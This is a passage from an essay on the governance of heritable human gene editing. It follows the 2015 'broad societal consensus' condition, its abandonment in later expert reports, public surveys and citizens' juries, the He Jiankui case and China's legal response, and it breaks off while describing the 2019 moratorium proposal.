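In *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), published by the National Academies, the summit's twelve organisers concluded that it would be "irresponsible" to go ahead with heritable editing in patients "unless and until" two conditions were met. The first was that "the relevant safety and efficacy issues have been resolved", based on a proper weighing of risks, possible benefits and alternatives. The second was that "there is broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Any use would also need regulatory oversight.

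The organisers required both conditions, so a method that was proven safe would still have to wait for society to agree. In 1974, by contrast, either a better evaluation of the hazards or adequate containment would have been enough to end the moratorium, so scientists could settle the matter among themselves. The 2025 statement on superintelligence resembles the 2015 clause, since it requires both expert agreement on safety and public support.

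The organisers asked for consensus on each "proposed application", not on heritable editing as a whole. Agreement to allow editing to prevent Huntington's disease would not cover its use for deafness, resistance to a virus, or height. This makes the question more manageable, because people can judge a specific use for specific patients. It also means that the ban could be lifted only one use at a time, and somebody would have to seek consensus for each.

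The organisers did not say who should judge whether consensus existed or how much agreement would count as "broad". They asked the four academies to create a continuing international forum with scientists, patients, people with disabilities, faith leaders, regulators, industry and members of the general public. The forum was to discuss possible uses, advise governments, draw up recommendations and help countries to coordinate, but it had no mandate to declare the condition met. The organisers also did not make clear whose consensus they meant. They acknowledged that each nation has the authority to regulate within its borders, but wrote that all nations share the human genome and that inherited changes would not stay in one country.

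The organisers' reasons for saying the criteria had not yet been met suggest how they would recognise consensus. They cited unexplored safety questions, the small number of compelling cases, and the legal or regulatory bans in many countries. If those bans count as evidence that society has not agreed, repealing them might count as evidence that it has. But the organisers did not develop the idea, and a parliament can repeal a ban by a narrow majority.

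The limit had no legal force. It would stay in place by default, although the organisers wanted it "revisited on a regular basis". They avoided a problem that had worried the scientists at Asilomar, a ban that stops the research needed to lift it. Laboratories could go on editing human embryos as long as nobody used the embryos to start a pregnancy. But clinical trials counted as clinical use, so they too would have to wait for consensus.

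### From consensus to public engagement

The first major change came fourteen months later. The two US academies, without the summit's British and Chinese hosts, had convened a committee of 22 experts, which reported in February 2017. Its critics often quote the words "should be permitted" from its main recommendation on heritable editing. As the National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017) has it in full, clinical trials "should be permitted only if done within a regulatory framework" with ten elements:

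1. There is no reasonable alternative.
2. The aim is to prevent a serious disease or condition.
3. Researchers edit only genes that convincing evidence shows to cause the disease or to predispose people strongly to it.
4. They convert those genes only to versions that are already common in the population and linked to ordinary health.
5. Credible data exist on the risks and the likely benefits.
6. Rigorous oversight protects the participants' health throughout the trial.
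7. Researchers plan to follow up the families over generations while respecting their autonomy.
8. The trial is as transparent as patients' privacy allows.
9. Officials keep reassessing the benefits and risks, for health and for society, with wide and continuing public participation.
10. Reliable oversight prevents any extension to other purposes.

The committee also called for much more research before any trial, and for trials only where there were compelling reasons. It said opponents might find the ten criteria so strict that no trial would ever qualify. US regulators could not consider an application, because of the provision in budget law that still blocks heritable editing.

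The list does not include consensus. The public appears in the ninth element, contributing to a reassessment that officials carry out. A government could therefore satisfy all ten elements while most of its citizens opposed the trial, provided it had given them a real chance to speak. Katherine Drabiak, a public health lawyer, argued in The Hastings Center's *Engineering Consensus in the Development of Genome Editing Policy* that the committee had "effectively lifted" the non-binding moratorium of 2015. That overstates the practical effect, since the committee approved no trial. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* more accurately reports that the US experts neither advocated immediate use nor called for a moratorium.

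Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, went further in July 2018, concluding that using heritable editing to influence the characteristics of future generations "could be ethically acceptable in some circumstances" if certain preconditions held. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* (Rosemann, Balen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Nuffield Council and the US committee both wanted extensive public participation before and during any clinical work, and credits both with a commitment to "broad societal consensus". That overstates the US report, because none of its ten elements requires people to agree. The Nuffield conclusion, as the paper quotes it, also makes editing depend on circumstances and safeguards, so both bodies had weakened the condition from consensus to participation.

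The second summit met in Hong Kong in November 2018, just as the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. The organisers condemned his work and repeated that any clinical use "remains irresponsible at this time". But the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) said it was time to define a "translational pathway", the steps from laboratory research to trials in patients. It said heritable editing could become acceptable if the risks were dealt with and there were independent oversight, a compelling medical need, no reasonable alternative, long-term follow-up and "attention to societal effects".

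That last phrase is all that remains of the consensus condition in the 2018 criteria. In summarising the 2015 statement, the organisers recalled that the first committee had called clinical use irresponsible "at that time" and had wanted international discussion to continue, but they omitted the "unless and until" clause. Five of the twelve people who signed the 2015 statement, including Baltimore and Doudna, also signed the 2018 one. The organisers expected public acceptability, and policy with it, to vary between jurisdictions, which implies that no worldwide consensus was needed. They also repeated the call for an international forum, three years after the academies' presidents had said they stood ready to create one.

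The two US academies and the Royal Society then set up an international commission, which reported in September 2020. Its task was to describe a responsible route to clinical use "should society conclude that heritable human genome editing applications are acceptable". These instructions assumed society's agreement and left others to establish it. According to Nicol and colleagues, the commission set clear and strict criteria for first uses, recommended extensive dialogue in society, and found that no single route would suit every application. Katie Hasson, quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Setting Aside Social Concerns and Public Participation, Scientific Committee Maps a Pathway*, noticed that the commission had also moved from what "society" might conclude to what a given country decides, which she thought amounted to rejecting global governance.

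The World Health Organization (WHO) set up its own expert committee in response to He's announcement, and in 2021 the committee published a governance framework, a position paper and recommendations. According to Nicol and colleagues, the framework's principles include broad participation, inclusion, transparency and social justice, and it includes detailed questions for governments about penalties, follow-up across generations and patients who travel abroad for treatment. Nicol and colleagues do not list consensus among its requirements. They read the WHO as giving cautious support in principle to heritable editing at some future stage, after more research and community engagement. The only consensus they report from that year is the "(almost) unanimous consensus" found by the European Commission's ethics advisers that heritable editing was not yet safe enough to use.

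After the third summit, in London in March 2023, the organisers described the public discussion and the policy debate as far from over. *The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing* (Geuverink, Houtman and colleagues, 2024) cites that statement. It describes a general trend in the documents since 2015 away from calling for consensus and asking whether to use the technology at all, and towards calling for clear, strict regulation and for conditions under which editing might be acceptable.

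The consensus clause was thus dropped, while the safety condition remained in every later document and became more detailed. Dropping the clause did not allow clinical use, because most countries still prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo under national laws that did not depend on the clause.

### How unusual the consensus condition was

*Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* (2018), by the Yale bioethicist Carolyn Brokowski, compares 61 statements on heritable editing that governments, academies, companies and professional bodies published between 2015 and early 2018. For each of several positions, it marks whether a statement expressly supports it, expressly rejects it, or leaves it unaddressed or unclear. Her entries for three of these positions add up to the following totals.

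| Position | Supported | Rejected | Not addressed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public input | 48 | 0 | 13 |
| Societal consensus | 5 | 1 | 55 |
| A moratorium | 9 | 3 | 49 |

The five statements that encouraged consensus came from the 2015 summit, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, a group of European science academies, a Latin American workshop, and, jointly, the American and Japanese gene therapy societies. The one that rejected it was a set of draft recommendations from California's stem cell agency. Brokowski classified the 2017 US report as encouraging public input but not addressing consensus.

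No statement in Brokowski's table both encourages consensus and calls for a moratorium. The Latin American workshop encouraged consensus and rejected a moratorium. The 2015 clause had the same effect as a conditional ban but did not use the word "moratorium", and the statements that called for a moratorium asked for other things. Her categories are broad, and "encouraged" covers anything from a passing remark to a strict requirement, but the difference between 48 and 5 is too large to be explained by how the statements were coded.

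Support for consensus was rare even though opposition to heritable editing was common. By Brokowski's count, 54% of the statements called it impermissible at the time, and another 11% agreed but allowed that certain conditions might change this. She also cites the German Ethics Council's observation that opinion had moved from "impermissible as long as risks have not been determined" towards "permissible if risks are accurately determined". Neither formula mentions what the public wants. The two are almost logically equivalent, but in the first the ban is the default and its opponents must argue for change, while in the second permission is the goal and only technical work remains.

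### Whether dropping consensus was a mistake

Françoise Baylis, a Canadian philosopher and one of the twelve organisers who signed the 2015 statement, accused the US academies of an "about-face". In her February 2017 article *Human germline genome editing*, she wrote that the second half of the clause had been "jettisoned" with "nary a word". She objected that the academies' committee had moved heritable editing from irresponsible to permissible in just over a year, although nothing in the science called for such haste. She also objected that the committee had never said who "the public" was, whereas the 2015 organisers had listed the groups they wanted to hear from, and that it had shifted the public's attention from whether to edit embryos at all to whether editing should go beyond disease to enhancing traits such as strength or intelligence.

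The charge about enhancement goes too far, since the committee's ninth criterion also gives the public a part in reassessing trials that aim to prevent disease. But Baylis is right on the central point that the committee treated the basic question as settled and asked people only about the terms. She suggests that the motives may have been scientific prestige and a lucrative market or, more charitably, that the committee's members may have found a broad consensus too daunting to attempt and been more confident that the safety problems could be solved. She has no direct evidence for either explanation.

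Baylis accepts that nobody had defined broad societal consensus or said how to recognise it, and that she has no complete answer herself. She starts from the philosopher John Beatty's work on groups that decide by "no-objection" or "let-stand". In Beatty's example, the Navajo discuss a matter until they all agree or until the opponents no longer think it worthwhile to press their view. Quakers look for a shared sense of direction and do not require every member to agree fully. Baylis adds the example of a women's peace camp, which counted a decision as consensual if nobody felt misunderstood or denied a proper hearing.

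On these accounts, consensus allows disagreement as long as the dissenters are willing to let the decision stand. This is less demanding than unanimity, but a poll cannot measure it, because polls record what people prefer and not whether they would accept losing. It is also hard to extend beyond the groups that Baylis describes. Quakers meet in one room, know one another and expect to make further decisions together. Baylis does not explain how the opponents of embryo editing in dozens of countries could signal that they had stopped objecting, or who would speak for them.

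Several defenders of the later approach start from this difficulty. Townsend (2020), in *Human genome editing*, thinks true consensus on whether to edit embryos may never be achievable. She still wants governments to consult widely, because consultation brings objections to light and builds trust. In her view, policymakers need not do what the public proposes, so long as they consider it properly and justify a different choice. She also denies that public agreement makes a policy right, because a majority can support something that violates human rights. She would let public opinion guide the rules only within the limits those rights set.

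The US committee gave a different reason in 2017. It expected people to accept the ten criteria on different grounds. Supporters of editing could see them as responsible science, doubters as protection against the harms they feared, and opponents as an obstacle that nobody would get past. People would then need to agree on the rules but not on whether heritable editing is desirable. The committee also expected each society to interpret vague terms such as "serious disease" according to its own history and values, with input from its public.

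Defenders also point to enforcement. Townsend cites Doudna's view that moratoria are "no longer strong enough as a countermeasure" to unethical work, and that stronger safeguards are urgently needed. This is a good argument for binding rules, but it has little bearing on who should decide whether to relax them. The 2015 organisers had already required regulatory oversight in addition to consensus, so the need for regulation does not explain why the consensus condition disappeared.

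Defenders of leaving the decision to each country do not fully answer the problem of travel. The British scientists, clinicians, regulators and patient groups whom Rosemann and colleagues interviewed expected couples to go to clinics in countries with weak rules, as some already do for surrogacy. The children would come home and, in time, have children of their own. A national decision therefore gives little protection to anyone who objects to heritable changes anywhere. But Townsend is right that agreement between governments is extremely hard to get, and a worldwide consensus condition might keep a treatment from families in one country because of objections in another.

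The strongest argument against the 2015 condition is that it was too vague to apply and perhaps impossible to meet. That would have been a reason to replace it openly, for example with a supermajority in a national parliament or the approval of a representative public body. None of the later expert groups argued for such a replacement. They switched to "input", "dialogue" and "engagement", which require officials to listen but don't specify any result that would make them stop.

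### What happened when researchers asked the public

When the organisers wrote their clause in 2015, researchers had published almost nothing on what the public thought of editing embryos with CRISPR. *A decade of public engagement regarding human germline gene editing* (Geuverink, Houtman and colleagues, 2024) searched twelve databases for studies in English and found 31 published by the end of 2023, none of them from before 2016. Nineteen were surveys, and the rest used interviews, focus groups, organised dialogues or a mixture of methods.

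*Predicting Public Attitudes Toward Gene Editing of Germlines* reports the best-known survey, in which 63% of 12,562 social media users from 185 countries supported editing embryos to prevent a debilitating or life-threatening disease. Respondents had a median age of 24, and 62% were men, so the sample does not represent any country's population. *Survey on the perception of germline genome editing among the general public* (Uchiyama, Nagai and Muto, 2018) covered 10,881 adults and 1,044 patients in Japan. Respondents generally accepted editing genes that cause disease, but many worried about the risks. *A Q methodology study on divergent perspectives on CRISPR-Cas9 in the Netherlands* summarises US data in which more than half of respondents supported heritable editing as therapy, and only a small group supported it for enhancement. Most, whatever their religious beliefs or knowledge of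 the subject, also wanted a public debate before anyone used the technology on people.

These results suggest that majorities in several countries might accept some medical uses, but they don't establish a consensus. Of the 31 studies that Geuverink and colleagues reviewed, 27 reported biased samples, often towards educated or white participants, and 19 were conducted online and so excluded people without internet access. In at least one survey, the researchers asked respondents to assume that editing was safe and effective. Most surveys also describe a general class of disease, whereas the 2015 clause required consensus on a particular proposed application.

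People who have no firm view also complicate any threshold. *Views of the Swiss public towards gene editing* reports widely spread answers to questions about 18 aspects of gene editing, many of them neutral. Seven percent of respondents gave ten or more neutral answers, and frequent neutral answers were more common among people with less education and among the very religious. Counting only people with an opinion would give these groups less weight.

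Citizens' juries avoid some of these weaknesses, because members hear evidence and argue with one another before they decide. The Australian jury met at the Museum of Australian Democracy in Canberra from 17 to 20 June 2021. Its 23 members considered the conditions under which human genome editing, heritable or not, might be acceptable. The interim report, quoted on a legal blog (barnoldlaw, 2021, *Genome Editing*), records twelve recommendations and important differences among the jurors. The University of Canberra describes the jurors as cautiously enthusiastic, with concerns about equity and ethics. Nicol and colleagues, who ran the project, found that jurors disagreed most about the status of the human embryo and its use in research.

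That disagreement is not universal. *A deliberative public engagement study on heritable human genome editing* (Thaldar, Shozi and colleagues, 2022) reports the first study of this kind in Africa, carried out in South Africa with 29 participants who had to learn about the subject before they deliberated. Nicol and colleagues cite it as a case in which the embryo's status received much less attention. Deliberation may reveal that countries disagree even about what the main moral question is, which makes a worldwide consensus harder to imagine.

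The British jury came closest to testing the consensus condition separately from safety. In September 2022, 21 people with personal experience of genetic disease met for four days near Cambridge to discuss whether a UK government should, under any circumstances, consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious genetic conditions. According to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022), the organisers chose the jurors partly at random from 95 eligible applicants. They aimed for three women to every man, as in genetics clinics, and for half the jury to come from ethnic minorities. They also favoured people who had considered testing their embryos. For the discussion, they assumed that editing would be accurate 100% of the time, which removed much of the safety question and left the jurors to discuss whether editing was right.

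The jurors voted 17 to 4 (81%) that the government should consider changing the law, which would pass a three-quarters rule but not a no-objection rule. Their fifteen recommendations included allowing editing only where there was no alternative, under a clear framework for choosing the conditions it could treat, and through publicly funded health services. The jurors rejected its use for enhancement. Some in the minority could not support embryo editing at present because of the inequalities that disabled people already face.

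The vote could not have met the 2015 condition, even for Britain. The jurors endorsed considering a change in the law, which falls well short of approving a treatment for a named disease. According to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023), they were not a random sample of the wider population. The people most likely to benefit from a technology have a strong claim to be heard, but their agreement does not show that society agrees. The jurors evidently recognised this, since they asked policymakers to involve scientists, clinicians, carers and the general public in any debate. Involve, which ran the sessions, lists further national juries confirmed or planned in countries including the United States, China, Brazil and France. Even if all of them voted yes, no institution is responsible for combining their results.

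The largest exercise in face-to-face discussion was in the Netherlands, where a group of researchers and institutions held 27 "DNA dialogues" between 2019 and 2021 with 804 members of the public and 20 patients and relatives. They adapted their methods for children, people with low literacy and people with a migrant background. A linked survey reached 2,795 people. The organisers recorded how acceptable participants found heritable editing, which values mattered to them, and what protections they wanted in practice and in society.

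A second Dutch project, running from 2022 to 2026, aims to include people whom such exercises usually miss, such as those with low trust in science. Its organisers still ask whether anyone should use heritable editing at all, a question that most expert reports no longer put first. But Geuverink and colleagues write that they want participants "to agree and disagree more precisely", not to reach consensus, either as unanimity or as a simple majority. They leave the decision to elected politicians.

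## He Jiankui and the responses to scientists who broke the agreed limits

The organisers of the 2015 summit had no means of stopping scientists who went ahead without waiting for proof of safety and society's agreement, as the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui did. When he announced the birth of gene-edited twins in November 2018, just before the Hong Kong summit, another woman was already pregnant with an edited embryo. About sixty people outside his study had known or suspected what he was doing, and none had stopped him.

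### The experiment and the published criteria

He Jiankui was an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen and had founded a DNA-sequencing company, Direct Genomics. *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (Cohen, 2019) reports that he recruited couples in which the husband had HIV. He used CRISPR on their IVF embryos to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells, hoping to make the children unable to catch the virus. The fathers were not going to infect the children anyway, because sperm washing, a standard procedure, removes HIV before fertilisation.

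Eight couples volunteered and one withdrew. Two women became pregnant and gave birth to three children. The twins, whom He called Lulu and Nana, were born in October 2018. By his own account, one of them had the edit in only one of her two copies of the CCR5 gene and so had no protection from HIV. Rothschild (2020), in *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*, adds that neither girl has the natural CCR5 variant that gives some people resistance. He could have frozen the embryos and tested the same changes in other cells first, but apparently did not try.

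In March 2017 He Jiankui applied to the ethics committee of a Shenzhen hospital, and the approval form carried seven signatures. The committee's chair had once been a director of Direct Genomics. The hospital later denied that the committee had met about the trial and said it suspected forgery. Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019) reported that He arranged for other people to take the volunteers' blood tests, because Chinese rules bar people with HIV from assisted reproduction. Couples received a 23-page consent form full of technical terms, which did not discuss how edits in the wrong place might affect a child. The trial offered them free IVF, supportive care and a daily allowance, together worth about $40,000.

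He Jiankui nevertheless maintained that he had followed the rules. Over dinner on 26 November 2018, Alta Charo, a bioethicist who had worked on the 2017 US report, asked him whether he understood the principles in that report and in the Nuffield Council's. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he answered. *For Rules on Creating ‘CRISPR babies’ from Edited Embryos* (Begley, 2019) reports that he made the same claim to the summit.

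He's claim to have met the ten criteria in the US report is wrong on several of them. Sperm washing was a reasonable alternative to editing. He had not converted the gene to a version already common in the population, the oversight relied on a forged certificate, and almost nobody outside his circle could have examined the trial. The criteria were also meant for officials to apply, but He judged his own trial and concluded that it met all of them. The committee had admitted that its criteria were "necessarily vague", which made this easier, although no reasonable reading would have excused forgery.

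Days before the news broke, *The CRISPR Journal* published an article in which He set out his own ethical principles for editing embryos. The journal later retracted it because he had not disclosed his conflicts of interest, according to Futurism. Early in 2017, five weeks before he applied for ethics approval, he had told a meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be extremely irresponsible.

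### The people who knew beforehand

Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist whom He hired, compiled the list of about sixty people and calls them the "circle of trust". They included scientists in China and the United States, business executives and at least one Chinese politician.

Several of the scientists objected, but they raised their objections with He himself. Matthew Porteus, a paediatric oncologist at Stanford who had helped write the 2017 US report, learned of the plan from He in January 2018. Porteus spent up to 45 minutes explaining why it was wrong and assumed that he had talked him out of it. By then the trial was well under way, and a first attempt to transfer an edited embryo had failed. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised Direct Genomics, warned that the experiment put a child's health at risk without meeting a medical need. After learning of the pregnancy, Mello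 told He that he would "rather not be kept in the loop".

Stephen Quake, who had supervised He's postdoctoral work at Stanford, says he advised against the experiment and, when He persisted, urged him to get the proper approvals. After learning of the pregnancy, Quake wrote to him, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, tried over several conversations to slow He down. Cohen writes that Hurlbut knew He wanted to do the experiment, but in Scientific American's *Stanford Clears Three Faculty Members of “CRISPR Babies” Involvement*, Hurlbut says He never told him of any plan to create pregnancies.

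Pei Duanqing, a stem cell scientist who was one of the summit's organisers and had served on the 2017 US committee, may also have known. Two unnamed sources told Cohen that He told Pei about the experiment a few months before the summit, and that Pei strongly criticised it. Pei declined to discuss it.

Other confidants helped. Steve Lombardi, a business consultant, approached investors about a "genetic medical tourism" company that He wanted to set up in China or Thailand, though Lombardi thought CRISPR was still too crude to use safely on embryos. Michael Deem, who had supervised He's doctorate at Rice University, attended the first consent meeting. STAT's *American Scientist Played More Active Role In 'CRISPR Babies' Project* (2019) reported that a manuscript submitted to *Nature* listed Deem as senior author. Deem's lawyers denied that he had met the parents of any edited child. Yu Jun,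 a Chinese genome scientist who was also at the meeting, told Cohen that he had been chatting with Deem and that what happened in the room was not his business.

In 1974 molecular biologists could rely on one another to notice and disapprove of a breach. He Jiankui's colleagues did notice, and many disapproved, but only in private, which had no effect. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, writes that those who spoke publicly afterwards said they had kept silent because they were uncertain what He intended. William Hurlbut said people had not been clear what to do.

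Both explanations are plausible. No international system monitored this research, and the forum that the 2015 organisers had asked for did not exist. A worried American scientist would have had to choose whether to alert a Chinese ministry, a hospital or a university, with no guarantee that any of them would act. This lack of a clear place to report does not excuse those who kept offering encouragement or business contacts.

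### From condemnation to prison

The news broke on 26 November 2018 because Antonio Regalado, a reporter for *MIT Technology Review*, found descriptions of the trial that He had posted in a Chinese clinical trial registry. He Jiankui had planned to announce the births a month or two after the summit, together with a published paper.

Scientists condemned He Jiankui within days. After his talk in Hong Kong, David Baltimore, who co-chaired the summit, blamed scientists' failure to regulate themselves. *The trust game* (Braun and Meacham, 2019) reports that 122 Chinese scientists signed a statement calling the affair a major blow to the image of their country's life sciences, and that China's vice minister for science called it "shocking and unacceptable". On 29 November, when the twins were about a month old, the government ordered He's team to stop work (*Could anyone have stopped gene-edited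 babies experiment?*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2018).

Investigators in Guangdong province reported on 21 January 2019 that He had evaded supervision, raised money and organised the research on his own, and used a fake ethics certificate, all for personal fame and gain. SUSTech dismissed him the same day, according to Scientific American's *Scientist behind "CRISPR Babies" Fired by University*. The university had earlier denied knowing about the project and asked for an independent inquiry by international experts. By August that inquiry had not taken place, and the Guangdong team had released neither its evidence nor its members' names. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, thinks the Chinese government must have known what He was doing. Church cites the state's capacity for surveillance but offers no direct evidence, and outsiders could not check the official version either.

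On 30 December a district court in Shenzhen convicted He of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. According to Xinhua's *Three sentenced in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), the court also convicted two colleagues from medical institutes in Guangdong. Zhang Renli received two years in prison, and Qin Jinzhou received a suspended sentence of 18 months. All three pleaded guilty. Zhai (2023), a bioethicist in Beijing, writes that two ministries also barred He from reproductive science and from further gene-editing research.

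When He Jiankui's experiment was announced in 2018, China's Criminal Law contained no offence of creating gene-edited babies, and the country's 2003 ethics guidelines on embryo research carried no penalties (Library of Congress, 2018). An institution that broke the rules on assisted reproduction could be fined at most 30,000 yuan. The court convicted He of practising medicine without qualifications and fined him 3 million yuan. It is unclear whether a licensed doctor who did the same thing could have faced this charge.

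In *Chinese Bioethicists* (Center for Genetics and Society, 2020), a group of Chinese bioethicists complained that the court had explained nothing, that the public had learned of the sentence only from Xinhua, and that the reported wording was ambiguous. The judgment therefore gave scientists little guidance on where the legal limit lay.

In the United States, Stanford and Rice investigated their own staff. Stanford appointed a faculty member and an outside investigator, who cleared Hurlbut, Porteus and Quake. The *Stanford statement on fact-finding review related to Dr. Jiankui He* records that the three had expressed serious concerns to He and had no research, financial or organisational ties to the experiment. Stanford released few other details. Rice opened an investigation of Deem in November 2018 but had announced no result by January 2020, according to The Rice Thresher's *Rice Ph.D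 graduate known as ‘CRISPR Baby’ scientist sentenced to three years* (2020). Neither university publicly punished anyone for knowing about the experiment, though China punished people who had carried it out.

### The rules China wrote afterwards

Li points out in *The criminal law regulatory logic and future pathways of gene editing technology* that before 2018, China governed gene editing mainly through administrative rules and ethical guidelines. Over the next six years, legislators and ministries added the penalties and review procedures that the He case had shown to be missing.

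| Date | Measure | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Civil Code | Research on human genes and embryos must follow the law and must not endanger health, violate ethical norms or harm the public interest |
| December 2020 | Amendment XI to the Criminal Law | Implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal became a crime |
| October 2021 | National Ethics Committee for Science and Technology | China gained a national ethics body covering life sciences, medicine and artificial intelligence |
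| February 2023 | Revised ethics review measures | Ethics review covered more research, including gene editing and new reproductive technologies |
| July 2024 | Ethical guidelines for human genome editing research | Clinical research on heritable editing must wait until several conditions hold, including social consensus |

The criminal clause took effect on 1 March 2021, as Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* reported, and carries a sentence of up to seven years, according to China Daily's *China ups IPR protection, lowers criminal liability age in new law amendment*. BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* calls this retrospective legislation that justifies jailing He. That is not literally true, because the court had already convicted him under the older offence, but legislators did create an offence specifically covering what he did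 only after he had gone to prison for a different one.

The 2024 guidelines restore the condition of "broad social consensus", which international expert groups had dropped. They call any clinical research on heritable editing irresponsible at present. Officials may consider it only when researchers have weighed the risks, benefits and alternatives and resolved the problems of safety and effectiveness, and when that consensus exists. Like the 2015 clause, whose wording they closely follow, the guidelines set no threshold for consensus and name nobody to decide whether it exists.

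*Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* interprets the guidelines as more supportive of innovation than earlier policy because they describe a route to clinical research. The paper also criticises Chinese lawmaking for giving patients and the public little part, which makes it hard to see how anyone would establish a social consensus. Even if officials announced one, they would still have to reconcile any trial with the criminal ban on implantation.

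Japan has also made the limit criminal law. On 17 July 2026 its parliament banned the implantation of edited embryos, punishable by up to ten years in prison and a fine of 10 million yen, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Unlike the Chinese guidelines, the law does not rely on scientists to comply voluntarily.

### Rebrikov and Cline

Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist, openly argued for heritable editing even after the He affair. He proposed to correct genes that cause inherited deafness and thought that parents, not scientists, should decide whether to go ahead. *Regulatory framework* (May 2025) reports that he had not begun because the Russian authorities had not approved the work. An approval requirement can stop a scientist who asks for permission or publicises his plans, but He Jiankui got round a similar requirement by faking the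 approval.

China responded to He much as the United States had responded to Martin Cline's attempt at gene therapy in 1980. Each scientist went ahead too soon and exposed a gap in oversight, which officials then filled.

### He after his release

He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and soon returned to public debate. The University of Kent's *Looking Back into the Future* (2023) explains that the organisers of a gene-editing meeting invited him because political sensitivity had prevented any open discussion with him in China. They held the meeting mainly in Chinese so that Chinese scientists and bioethicists could take part.

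By January 2026, He Jiankui was 41 and living in a government-backed research centre north of Beijing. Vesti.bg's *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн*, drawing on an interview he gave to *The New York Times*, describes him as neither silenced nor fully rehabilitated. The authorities had taken his passport, so he could not travel abroad. A sponsor he would not name paid for a spacious flat and a bodyguard. He said he had resumed gene-editing research in a Beijing laboratory, using only mice, on Alzheimer's disease and Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting condition. He also said that a state-funded medical academy in Shenzhen had offered him a job.

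If this account is accurate, the ban on He's gene-editing research has either ended or gone unenforced. China Daily (2020) described it as a lifetime ban from research in the field. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William's son, has known He for years. He finds it odd that a state that routinely censors people lets the scientist speak freely, and thinks officials now see him as a potential asset in the technological rivalry with the West.

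He Jiankui did not apologise in the interview, saying that people had not been ready for his work. He cited a Sun Yat-sen University survey, in which most Chinese respondents supported gene editing to prevent disease, as evidence that they now are. He was in effect claiming that the consensus came late. But people can support gene editing to prevent disease without agreeing to his use of it, on children whose fathers could already avoid infecting them. The 2015 clause called for consensus on each application before anyone began.

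He Jiankui also welcomed new Chinese rules on biomedical technologies as a sign that the country was opening up. Holod's *Китайский «доктор Франкенштейн» назвал лидера в области генной инженерии* (2026) reports that the rules prohibit changing the DNA of human reproductive cells but put the health authorities in charge of research that involves manipulating and implanting embryos. It is unclear whether officials will ever use that power to permit a birth.

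### Whether the limit held

There is substantial evidence that the limit held. Scientists in China and abroad rejected the experiment almost unanimously, and a court imprisoned He Jiankui for it. China and Japan have since made implanting edited embryos a crime. *Regulatory framework* cites a 2020 survey of 96 countries that found none permitting heritable editing and 70 with clear policies against it. Press accounts of He's career from early 2026 still mention only the three children from his trial.

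The absence of reported births is only weak evidence that no more gene-edited babies have been born. A clinic that wanted customers would probably advertise, and a scientist who wanted fame would publish, as He intended to. But parents and doctors who wanted privacy could keep an edited birth secret, and nobody routinely tests newborns for signs of CRISPR. As far as the record shows, no second scientist has openly defied the limit, which is still a considerable achievement.

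However, the limit did not stop He in 2018. Neither the scientists' statements nor the private objections of his confidants delayed his clinical trial. The Chinese state had the power to stop him but used it only after the twins were born. Punishment could deter others and keep He out of the laboratory for a time, but it could not reverse the changes to the children's DNA.

Critics also blame the experts for making the limit less clear. Benjamin Hurlbut argues that the 2017 US report helped make He's experiment possible because it did not draw a clear enough red line. Braun and Meacham think the academies' new wording in 2017 weakened the limit at least a year before the twins were born. Richard Hynes, a biologist who helped write the report, replied that nothing in it gave He permission, and that it called for government regulation as well as self-regulation. Charo asked whether anyone could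 believe He would have stopped just because her committee had recommended a moratorium.

Charo is probably right about He, who forged his approval and concealed the trial. A stricter report might have had more effect on the people around him. If the experts had called the experiment forbidden instead of permissible under strict criteria, Quake's advice to seek proper approval would have made little sense, and a confidant would have had a clearer reason to warn the authorities. The change in wording gave He something to cite and left his confidants less certain that they should intervene, though it did not cause the experiment.

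Some professional bodies have softened their language further since the scandal. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". Neither label allows anyone to proceed, and the criminal laws in China and Japan do not depend on the society's categories. But the society's wording has loosened, as the consensus clause did, and He's punishment did not reverse that trend.

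A ban on superintelligence would be harder to enforce. He Jiankui's experiment directly harmed at most a few families, and the authorities could take their time investigating it afterwards. If the risks that the 2025 statement describes are real, a prison sentence after someone had built a superintelligence would come too late, so enforcement would have to stop them before they finished.

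## The 2019 call for a global moratorium with national opt-out

On 13 March 2019, less than four months after He Jiankui announced the birth of the twins, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, 2019) in *Nature*. The paper brought back the consensus condition that the US academies had left out of their 2017 report, and added a fixed-length pause. Under its plan, each country would look for consensus among its own people, and could then go ahead even if other countries objected.

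Eric Lander, the lead author, was president of the Broad Institute, a genetics research centre run by MIT and Harvard. His co-authors included the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier. Paul Berg, who had led the call for the 1974 moratorium, also signed, as did Françoise Baylis, who had helped write the 2015 clause and criticised the academies for abandoning it.

### The steps of the proposal

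Lander and his co-authors wanted governments to promise that they would not approve any clinical use of heritable editing unless certain conditions held. The promise would be voluntary, and it would work in four steps:

1. For a fixed period, no country allows any clinical use. The authors suggested that five years might be appropriate.
2. A country that then wants to allow a particular use gives public notice and discusses the plan with other countries, for about two years.
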